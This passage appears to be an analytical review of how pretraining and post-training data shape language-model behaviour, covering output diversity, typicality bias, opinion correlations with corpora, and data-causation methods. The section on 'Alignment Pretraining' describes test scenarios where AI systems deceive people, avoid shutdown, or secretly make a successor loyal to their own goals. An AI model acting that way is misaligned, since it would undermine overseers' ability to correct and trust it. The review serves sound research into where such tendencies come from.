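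The two kinds of loss also affect how much repeated sampling helps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, since Think was already right 93% of the time and its answers hardly differed. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, every model was less accurate with the most common answer than with a single greedy answer.

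Both sides of a debate over a bridge toll can be legitimate, so if post-training narrows a model's answers to such a question, it removes a legitimate view. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested subjects, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and more often than Instruct's did. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of opinion or incoherence, or which perspectives were lost.

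### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference data can narrow a model's outputs even if raters have no opinion on the subject. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They measure typicality by the probability that a base model gives to an answer, and model the reward as

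r(y) = true merit of y + α ln p₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the KL formula gives

p\*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × e^(true merit/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If all the answers have equal merit, only the power of γ remains, which is the whole-answer sharpening described earlier. When α equals β, γ is 2. The bias favours typical texts rather than majority opinions as such, so a minority view with one standard wording could gain from it, as in the earlier decoding example.

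Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may also assign the clearer one a higher probability. The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls as an answer gets longer.

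Zhang and colleagues found that a change of prompt restores some of the variety. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. The probabilities may not be the important part, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as simply asking for all the possible answers, or worse. On one set of simple questions, after 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version with probabilities did slightly better.

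### Models that are too varied

A model can also be more varied than the people it imitates. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

If the target population splits 80 to 20 on the toll, its collision probability, the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the population's. A model that splits 95 to 5 has an R of 1.33 and is too narrow. One that splits 50 to 50 has an R of 0.74 and is too varied, which is called over-dispersion.

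Researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Gemma. On three large opinion surveys, each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer. Three of the models gave less varied answers than people did, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model was close to the human level. The researchers also compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions to programming problems. Both Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human solutions and both Gemma models' programs were less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

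The programming comparison includes only programs that could be parsed, and one Qwen model had usable results for just 986 of 2,647 problems before fine-tuning. The survey figures use the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, which can differ from the spread of answers it writes. But the results show that post-training doesn't always narrow a model's outputs, and that the same model can be too narrow on one task and too varied on another.

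When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on human answers, the ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. After about 3,000 survey examples, every median was within 10% of the human level. Very small datasets could move a ratio further from 1, and on one survey the smaller Qwen model's ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety. The two results are compatible because in both studies the model came to resemble its fine-tuning data, which was narrow in Springer's study and as varied as the survey respondents in Skobelev's. After supervised fine-tuning, a model's outputs may therefore roughly match the proportions of the demonstrations rather than those of the pretraining corpus.

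Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the divergence from the target to the model:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √D(target‖model)

A model that closely matches the target must therefore have about the right amount of variety, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, a model that supported the toll 80% of the time would have a collision probability of 0.68 and an R of 1, even though it had reversed the majority.

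## How much of the pretraining data's influence remains after post-training

Post-training can greatly change how often a model produces different kinds of output, but it starts from what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much pretraining still affects the finished assistant. Some think it supplies knowledge and skills, while post-training determines how the model behaves. Others think pretraining leaves behavioural tendencies that later training only partly changes. If post-training determines behaviour, counting opinions or behaviours in the pretraining data would do little to predict an assistant's answers. If tendencies persist, the count is still useful, though a behaviour that is more common in the data won't necessarily be more common in the assistant.

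### Evidence that post-training decides

The most direct test keeps the base model fixed and varies the post-training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3, an open set of post-training data. It measures faithfulness, meaning how closely a model sticks to a document in its prompt. Removing the safety examples from the post-training data raised faithfulness in safety-related tests by 2.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. Everything else stayed the same, so the safety examples had probably been lowering faithfulness in these tests. In tests of general capability, though, removing them slightly lowered faithfulness. Most failures in the general tests came from the model relying on its own knowledge instead of the document, and much of that knowledge presumably came from pretraining.

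Opinion surveys provide an older and more striking example. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions. For a question with N answers in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the similarity between a model and a group of people is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. With only two answers, this is 1 minus the difference between the two shares. A model that opposed the toll 95% of the time would have a similarity of 0.85 to a public that was 80% opposed.

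| Model | Similarity to people earning under $30,000 | Similarity to people earning $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI base model (davinci) | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| OpenAI tuned model (text-davinci-003) | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| AI21 base model (j1-grande) | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| AI21 tuned model (j1-grande-v2-beta) | 0.813 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's base model was closest to people on low incomes and political moderates, while its tuned model was closest to people on high incomes and liberals. The tuned model was also less similar to every income group than the base model was, because it typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. AI21's tuned model hardly differed from its base model, so post-training doesn't always change which people a model resembles.

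The companies didn't fully describe these models, so each pair may differ in more than post-training. The researchers also had no counts of opinions in the pretraining data, so they couldn't use the survey results to test the proportional claim directly.

### Evidence that pretrained tendencies persist

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further. They call this elasticity, and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. Here, the larger dataset is the stiffer spring, and further training is the pull. In simplified form, the law is

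size of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ size of post-training data × loss of fit to it

where loss of fit is the increase in the divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the dataset. With 550 billion tokens of pretraining and 4 billion of post-training, the model's fit to the post-training data would worsen about 140 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation treats training as compressing all the datasets together, so it ignores their order. This is a serious omission because the same text can have a much larger effect late in training than early on. Ji and colleagues consider the theory's main limitation to be their assumption about how probability is spread within each dataset.

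Their first experiment tested whether moving a model back towards its pretrained behaviour is easier than moving it further away. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on the outputs of earlier ones gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though the difference was sometimes under 1%. The two directions used different texts, so part of the difference may come from how predictable those texts were.

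In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more first-round training started the second round with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a quick return to pretrained behaviour. However, the second round taught the opposite of the first, so scores would be expected to drop even if pretraining had no influence. Larger models and those with more pretraining may also have dropped faster simply because they learn faster from a few examples.

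### Training on good and bad examples of AI behaviour

Unlike both earlier lines of evidence, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the pretraining data itself in a controlled way. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For two of the models, machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. In one model's documents, the AI systems behaved badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In the other's, they considered similar actions but behaved well. A third model's data had no added documents, and a fourth's had most text about AI filtered out.

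Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either make it adopt the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI system's own goals. The score is how often a model picks the bad action, which the researchers call misaligned. Their documents covered the situations in 2,671 "matched" questions but not those in another 1,503 "held-out" questions. They varied the wording of each prompt and the order of the options, and averaged the results.

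| Base model | Bad action, matched questions | Bad action, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified data | 45% | 40% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |

Good and bad examples were added in equal shares, but the good ones had a much larger effect. They lowered the rate by 36 points on matched questions and 34 on held-out ones, while the bad examples raised it by 6 points on matched questions and had no effect on held-out ones. This may be because the web text already contained many stories and warnings about dangerous AI. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, mostly because it mentioned an intelligent machine or other non-human entity alongside negative words. The filter was deliberately broad, so the true share of text about dangerous AI must be lower, but Tice and colleagues describe naturally occurring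 text about well-behaved AI as rare. An extra 1% would then be a much larger proportional increase in good examples than in bad ones. If learning slows as examples accumulate, as it does for memorised facts, the good examples would have the larger effect.

The form of the text mattered too. In a separate test, the researchers added 881 million tokens of fiction with friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This improved the answers much less than documents written about the test situations did, although both kinds would be equivalent in a count of text about well-behaved AI.

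### What remained after identical post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million conversations from Olmo 3's instruction data followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. They also trained some models on the added documents only during mid-training, and others only in an extra billion tokens of training after mid-training, half of which came from the added documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the matched questions.

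| Added documents | Base model | Post-trained, no role in the prompt | Post-trained, "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| None, AI text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Bad, throughout | 51% | 27% | 27% |
| Bad, mid-training only | 67% | 45% | 47% |
| Bad, extra stage only | 74% | 46% | 48% |
| Good, throughout | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Good, mid-training only | 6% | 24% | 20% |
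| Good, extra stage only | 1% | 15% | 14% |

The good examples still had a large effect after post-training. Before post-training, the model with good examples throughout was 36 points better than the unmodified one. Afterwards, it was 22 points better with no role in the prompt, 29 points better when the prompt called it an AI assistant, and 25 points better (9% versus 34%) when the prompt described a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. This is good evidence that pretraining can leave tendencies that ordinary post-training does not remove.

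However, the model with bad examples throughout went from 6 points worse than the unmodified model to 8 points better. On the held-out questions, it chose the bad action 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the unmodified model. The reversal appeared with all four system prompts the researchers tried. Under the reweighting formula with a fixed reward, the models would have stayed in their original order on any single question.

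The models that saw bad examples only late remained worse than the unmodified model. The model with bad examples throughout received the same kind and amount of bad text in mid-training as the mid-training-only model, plus 5 billion tokens of it earlier. Yet its rate of bad actions after post-training was lower, at 27% compared with 45%. The rate was already lower in the base models, at 51% compared with 67%, so the claim that more bad examples lead to more bad actions may have failed before post-training began.

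Each result comes from a single training run, so repeating the pretraining with a different random starting point might give a different result. The published error ranges cover only differences between prompts. The unmodified model was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position. Averaging over both orders pulls such a model's score towards 50%, which may partly explain its score of 35%. The other models were less affected by position, so it is unlikely to explain the 18-point difference between the two models that had bad examples in mid-training.

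### Are familiar behaviours easier to remove?

Tice and colleagues suggest that the reversal happens because examples of bad behaviour make it easier for post-training to target that behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this idea on toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points, and used an automatic system to rate the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 100.

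Before any treatment, the score was 41.4 with no 4chan text in the data and 49.5 when 4chan made up 10% of it. The relationship between the share of 4chan text and the score changed after post-training.

| 4chan share of pretraining data | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
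| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

With DPO, raising the 4chan share of the pretraining data from 0% to 15% lowered the toxicity score by 12 points. On a second set of prompts, the score fell from 29.7 with no 4chan text to about 13 at 10% and 15%. Supervised fine-tuning had a much smaller effect, with less than 2 points between the best and worst results on the first set of prompts. In every case, toxicity rose again at 20%.

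The proposed mechanism concerns how a model represents a concept internally. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features share directions in its internal activity. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If a feature is at right angles to all the others, Eᵢ is 0, and one can change it without disturbing them. If it shares a direction with another feature, Eᵢ is 1. In a small artificial model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

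A more distinct representation should make toxicity easier to suppress. To test this, the researchers shifted the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it wrote. A weak shift lowered the toxicity score to 36.3 in the model trained on clean text and to 16.3 in the model whose training data was 10% 4chan, and barely harmed general text prediction in either. A strong shift lowered the scores to 19.8 and 2.6, but harmed text prediction more, especially in the 4chan model.

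This mechanism fits much of what happened after Tice's post-training. The prompts for the base models also said the model was an AI, so the last column of Tice's table is the fairest comparison. The unmodified model's rate of bad actions fell by only 4 points, while the rates of the three models with added bad examples fell by 20 to 26. The model without AI text did not improve. Bad examples may therefore have made bad behaviour easier to remove, regardless of when in training the model saw them. The late-trained models may still have ended up worse than the unmodified one because they started 22 to 29 points worse, whereas the model with bad examples throughout started only 6 points worse.

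Post-training doesn't simply pull every model towards the same level, because one model fell from 51% to 27% while another fell only from 45% to 41%. But the explanation based on Li's results also has gaps. It doesn't explain why the model with bad examples throughout improved sharply at the start of mid-training, before any post-training and while still seeing bad examples. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their setup that would explain this. They also used a much smaller share of bad text than the 10% to 15% that worked best in Li's experiment, and the safety examples in their post-training were mainly about harmful requests and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking. A better test would be to measure how distinctly the models represent misaligned behaviour, which is possible because Tice and colleagues released their models.

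### When training continues

If models are elastic, further fine-tuning should bring back pretrained behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of bad actions stayed close to their post-training levels. This is evidence against a general tendency to revert, but it doesn't contradict Ji's experiments, where models were trained on the opposite of what they had just learned.

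*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests how both results could be right. It extends the elasticity theory to individual examples and proposes that those furthest from the model's predictions are most likely to cause reversion. Tice's extra training used questions the models had already seen in mid-training, and code from the same collection as their post-training data. If the proposal is right, such familiar material would cause little reversion. A fairer test would use harmless but unfamiliar text.

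By contrast, when the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all four became broadly misaligned. Even the one pretrained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The influence of those examples, which made up 1% of the pretraining data, had survived ordinary post-training but did not consistently protect the model against a small amount of harmful data. This supports the position that late training decides behaviour, at least when it directly rewards harmful answers.

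### How far the results carry over

Tice's main tests are all single questions with two options, so they measure which action a model selects, not what it would do over a long task with tools and consequences. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research at Anthropic in which a model behaved safely on chat-like prompts after alignment training but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, which take several steps. A low score on two-option questions could therefore overstate how much post-training changed the model.

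The models were also all the same size and had no reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely. More thorough post-training might remove more of the pretrained differences. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chose the bad action on 15% of the matched questions when the prompt gave it no role, close to the 13% for Tice's model with good examples throughout. Olmo 3 differed in both pretraining data and post-training, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible for its result. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the same hypothesis, that depictions of misaligned AI can make models misaligned, and how far such training carries over to other situations.

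### Which results break the monotone claim

The survey comparison and the elasticity experiments don't vary a behaviour's share of the pretraining data, so they can't test the monotone claim. They show only that post-training can change learned tendencies and that further training can undo some of the change. The unequal effects of Tice's good and bad examples contradict the proportional claim but are consistent with the monotone one, since each kind of example either moved the base model in the expected direction or did not move it.

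Li's results with DPO are the strongest evidence against the monotone claim. Toxicity fell over several increases in the share of toxic text, each mixture had two training runs, and a second set of prompts gave a similar result. At a 10% share, the same text made the untreated models more toxic, so the reversal depends on what happened after pretraining. Tice found a reversal for a different behaviour and in larger models, but with only one run per condition. The comparison with the mid-training-only model suggests that more bad examples can also reduce bad behaviour in a base model. Li's experiment did not find this, so this result most needs replication.

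The same effect could occur with the bridge toll. Suppose post-training rewards neutral answers. A model that has seen many clear arguments against the toll may represent opposition more distinctly, which would make opposition easier to suppress. Raising opposition from 80% to 90% of the corpus could then make the finished assistant oppose the toll less often.

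## What a correlation between data and behaviour can show

Retraining a model on altered data is expensive, so most claims about where a behaviour comes from rest on comparing something counted in a finished corpus with something measured in the finished model. Ceron and colleagues did this on a large scale for political opinion, and found an average correlation of 0.88 between the positions in training data and those that models take. This is good evidence that data and behaviour vary together across political issues, but much weaker evidence that their proportions match or that changing the data would change the model.

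### Measuring opinion in data and in models

The researchers took random samples from five training datasets and used the whole of a sixth, leaving out code, maths and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The last two columns of the table give the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents and its 95% confidence interval.

| Dataset | Used for | Left per right | Interval |
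|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 1.77 | 1.73 to 1.82 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 1.66 | 1.59 to 1.73 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 2.27 | 2.17 to 2.38 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 2.55 | 2.45 to 2.66 |
| Demonstrations | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 6.28 | 5.75 to 6.90 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 DPO | 4.46 | 4.17 to 4.80 |

The post-training sets are more one-sided than the pretraining and mid-training sets, but a smaller share of their documents has a political leaning (about 2.5%, compared with 5.4%).

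The correlation uses a different measure. A third language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as expanded social welfare or restrictive migration. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the stance of a dataset on a policy is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

It runs from −1, when every document with a position opposes the policy, to 1, when every one supports it. For the bridge toll, with 200 documents in favour and 800 against, it would be −0.6.

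The researchers measured the models' stances using 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. These applications are websites that match voters with parties. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers combined six wordings of each statement with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers to give each model a score between −1 and 1 on each policy. They then calculated the correlation across the eight policies for each pair of model and dataset.

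| Model | Dataset | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (final version) | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
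| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Five of the seven rows are versions of Olmo 3, so the average of 0.88 mostly describes one model family. Counting each family once, with its main pretraining corpus, gives an average of 0.82.

The interval for Pythia includes zero. Ceron and colleagues attribute this to the large number of invalid answers, since a base model often fails to follow the instructions. That is plausible, because noisy answers would lower the correlation even in a model that had absorbed its data perfectly. But noise may not be the whole explanation, because Pythia also leaned slightly towards restrictive migration, although slightly more of The Pile's documents oppose it than support it.

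### Slope and offset

The Pearson correlation between corpus values x and output values y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference between data and outputs, and dividing by the spreads removes any difference in scale. If y = a + bx exactly, the correlation is 1 for every offset a and every positive slope b. The proportional claim is much stricter, since it requires a to be 0 and b to be 1.

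In this example, three models answer questions about four local disputes on which the corpus is fairly evenly split. The figures are the percentages opposed.

| Dispute | Corpus | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium | 40 | 20 | 60 | 48 |
| Cycle lane | 45 | 35 | 65 | 49 |
| Curfew | 55 | 65 | 75 | 51 |
| Bridge toll | 60 | 80 | 80 | 52 |

All three models' answers correlate perfectly with the corpus. Model A's answers are three times as far from an even split as the corpus is. Model B's answers oppose every proposal, including the two that most of the documents support. Model C's answers are close to an even split.

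In Olmo 3, for example, the base model takes the same sides as the post-trained versions but less strongly, yet the correlation with the data hardly changes between stages. The slope would show this difference in strength. It equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the outputs and divided by the spread of the corpus values, so anyone with both sets of stances can calculate it. A slope above 1 would mean the model exaggerates the differences between issues, and the offset would show whether it leans further one way than the data.

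### Eight issues with one pattern

Eight points can't determine a correlation precisely. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

tanh[artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)]

where n is the number of points. With r at 0.88 and eight policies, this gives 0.46 to 0.98, the published interval for Falcon2. With 100 policies it would give 0.83 to 0.92. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although someone who supports more welfare spending is more likely to support environmental regulation too. The eight policies therefore contain less information than eight unrelated topics would.

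The wording of the policies adds to the problem. Support is the left-wing position on four policies and the right-wing position on the other four. All six datasets lean left on all eight, so their stances are positive on the first four and negative on the rest. The table uses the published document counts to compare RefinedWeb with a hypothetical model that leans equally left on every policy, whatever the balance in its data.

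| Policy | Support | Oppose | RefinedWeb stance | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Restrictive migration | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.5 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.5 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.5 |
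| Liberal economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.5 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.91, compared with 0.88 for Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. A model with a general lean to the left can therefore show a high correlation in this test without having learned anything about the balance of opinion on individual policies.

Rewording the policies so that support is always the left-wing position would remove this effect. The uniform model would then score 0.5 on every policy, and the correlation would be undefined because its scores would not vary. A real model would correlate strongly with its data only if it leaned furthest left on the policies where its data did. Law and order provides some evidence of this, since it has one of the weakest stances in most of the datasets and most of the models, but it is only one policy out of eight.

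### Matching a corpus the model never saw

The stances of the four pretraining and mid-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997. This limits what a match with any one of them can show. If a model correlates with corpus A at r₁, and corpus A correlates with corpus B at r₂, the model's correlation with corpus B must lie within

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

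For Falcon2, r₁ is 0.88 and r₂ is 0.997, so its correlation with The Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91, about as high as its correlation with its own corpus. Ceron and colleagues deliberately chose model families whose datasets don't overlap, which lets them show that the leftward skew isn't peculiar to one dataset. But different samples of the web can have nearly the same balance of opinion without sharing any documents, and a correlation then can't identify which sample shaped the model.

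In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' opinions with their training data on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. They searched five public corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. They then asked eight models for their own view, 30 times per case. The answers of two post-trained versions of OLMo correlated with the ratings for Dolma, the corpus they had trained on, at 0.63 and 0.57. But the answers of GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data is not public, also correlated significantly with the ratings for Dolma and two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. Dolma may therefore be a good proxy for opinion on the web, and its correlation with OLMo's answers doesn't establish that training on Dolma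 caused them.

Xu and colleagues also show why comparing two correlations by eye is unreliable. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its training data, and at 0.48 with the answers of Democrats in a survey. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not, according to the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable. To claim that a model reflects one particular corpus, researchers need to run this kind of test against other corpora.

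Another difficulty is that political issues differ in more than their share of the corpus. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found the same problem with test scores. When they translated one task into several languages, Pythia did best in English, the language closest to its training text. But when they compared different tasks, none of six measures of similarity to the training data correlated significantly with the scores or with one another. Tasks vary in difficulty for other reasons too. Guessing whether someone wrote a forum post before or after noon involves much the same text as guessing which forum it came from, but Pythia could do only the second.

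By contrast, Kim and colleagues held each test fixed while varying the corpus, and found that accuracy rose with similarity on every test. The political studies resemble the comparison between tasks, because they hold the corpus fixed and compare issues. If one statement is more extreme than another, or post-training discourages opinions on one subject in particular, the correlation could hide a real effect of the data or suggest one that isn't there.

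### Errors in the count

The share of left-leaning documents that a classifier finds is its recall for the left. On news articles with human labels, the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used had a recall of 0.59 for the left and 0.75 for the right. It therefore undercounts both sides, but the left more. If it never flagged a neutral document by mistake, then

true ratio = measured ratio × 0.75/0.59

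This would raise the ratio for Dolma 3 from 1.77 to 2.25. On documents from Dolma itself, recall was 0.81 for the left and 0.89 for the right, which would give a ratio of 1.94. Both corrected figures lie outside the published interval of 1.73 to 1.82 because that interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes.

False alarms could matter even more, since about 94% of the documents count as neutral. The classifier gave a leaning to 14% of the neutral news articles. It must do far better on ordinary web text, because it gave a leaning to only 6% of all the documents in Dolma 3. But if it wrongly flags even 2% of neutral documents, those mistakes make up almost a third of everything it flags. Correcting for them and for the recall on news articles gives a true ratio of about 3.0 if the mistakes are split equally between left and right, or about 1.15 if they all fall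 on the left. The test of political leaning on labelled Dolma documents included no neutral ones, so it can't be used to measure these mistakes.

The direction of the skew is more certain than its size. As another check, the researchers matched documents in Dolma 3 to news outlets whose leaning they knew. Of the matched documents, 85% came from left-leaning outlets, but the list of outlets included 74 left-leaning ones and only 20 right-leaning ones.

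Unequal recall affects the correlation much less. Suppose the true left-wing shares on three issues are 60%, 70% and 80%. With the recall figures for news, the measured shares would be 54%, 65% and 76%. All three are too low, but the gaps between them hardly change, so the correlation changes little.

Errors that differ between policies are more serious. Two people labelling the same documents agreed well on environmental protection, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but their kappa on restrictive financial policy was only 0.48. Random errors of this kind usually lower a correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger than the measured one.

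Errors that affect both sides of the comparison can raise the correlation. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to rate the documents and also tested it as one of the eight models. If its own opinions bias how it rates ambiguous documents, its answers will agree with its ratings whatever the documents contain. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human annotator's, which limits the problem but does not rule it out. Ceron and colleagues avoided using the tested models as judges, but their judges probably learned from similar web text, so the judges' mistakes may still resemble the tested models' opinions.

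### Common causes

Even a precise correlation between the right corpus and the model's behaviour can have more than one explanation. The opinions of people who write online shape the pretraining corpus. They probably also shape post-training data, both through the raters and developers who produce it and through other models trained on web text, which generated many of Olmo 3's demonstrations. An assistant could therefore get its political positions entirely from post-training and still match its pretraining corpus.

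Olmo 3's base model provides some evidence against this, since it correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3 before any post-training. For the finished assistant, it is harder to tell how much each stage of training contributed. Ceron and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already established the match, because the correlation rises only from 0.91 with the mid-training data to 0.96 with the demonstrations. They may be right about which side the model takes, but a correlation of 0.91 has little room to rise, and a correlation would not show a change in the strength of the model's opinions.

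Xu and colleagues found no significant link between OLMo's opinions and its post-training data. However, they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in the demonstrations and only 10 in the preference data, so the result is weak evidence that post-training had no effect.

Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal" and say the correlations don't establish that altering the data would shift a model's behaviour in proportion. The study supports the correlational claim but doesn't test the monotone claim, because nobody changed the share of a view in the training data and retrained the model.

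### Designs that come closer to a cause

The most direct test of whether data causes a behaviour is to retrain the model on altered data, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about well-behaved AI systems. This requires a full pretraining run for each version of the data, or several to rule out chance.

Removing documents is a variant of the same design. Kim and colleagues filtered two web corpora by how well each document's words fitted their target tests, then trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on the best 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. On one of the corpora, accuracy on the target tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement in fit. Predicting the effect of a change in the data requires a slope like this. With five selections, two corpora and three random seeds, the design took 30 training runs. It also relies on the assumption that the filter changes nothing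 else that matters. Selecting documents by their words probably changes their subject and style too, but a general gain in quality is unlikely to explain the rise in accuracy, because four other tests showed no similar trend.

Influence estimates avoid retraining the model. Ruis and colleagues used them to link maths answers to documents showing a procedure. The estimates rely on the assumption that the effect of a tiny change in a document's weight is a good guide to the effect of removing the document. They also work best for single documents, whereas a corpus share is a property of thousands. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which existing influence methods failed to trace facts reliably to their sources.

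Elazar and colleagues instead estimated causal effects from existing data and models. They studied BERT, an older type of model that fills in a missing word. In its training data, the browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. If BERT completes "Safari is a product of" with "Apple", it may have learned who makes Safari, or it may just be choosing the company that appears most often with Safari. The researchers therefore added prompts such as "Safari was sold to", where "Apple" is probably the wrong answer.

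They then drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables they believed affect which others, and used it to decide what to hold constant. If X is the suspected cause, Y the model's prediction and Z the variables that could distort the comparison, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over z

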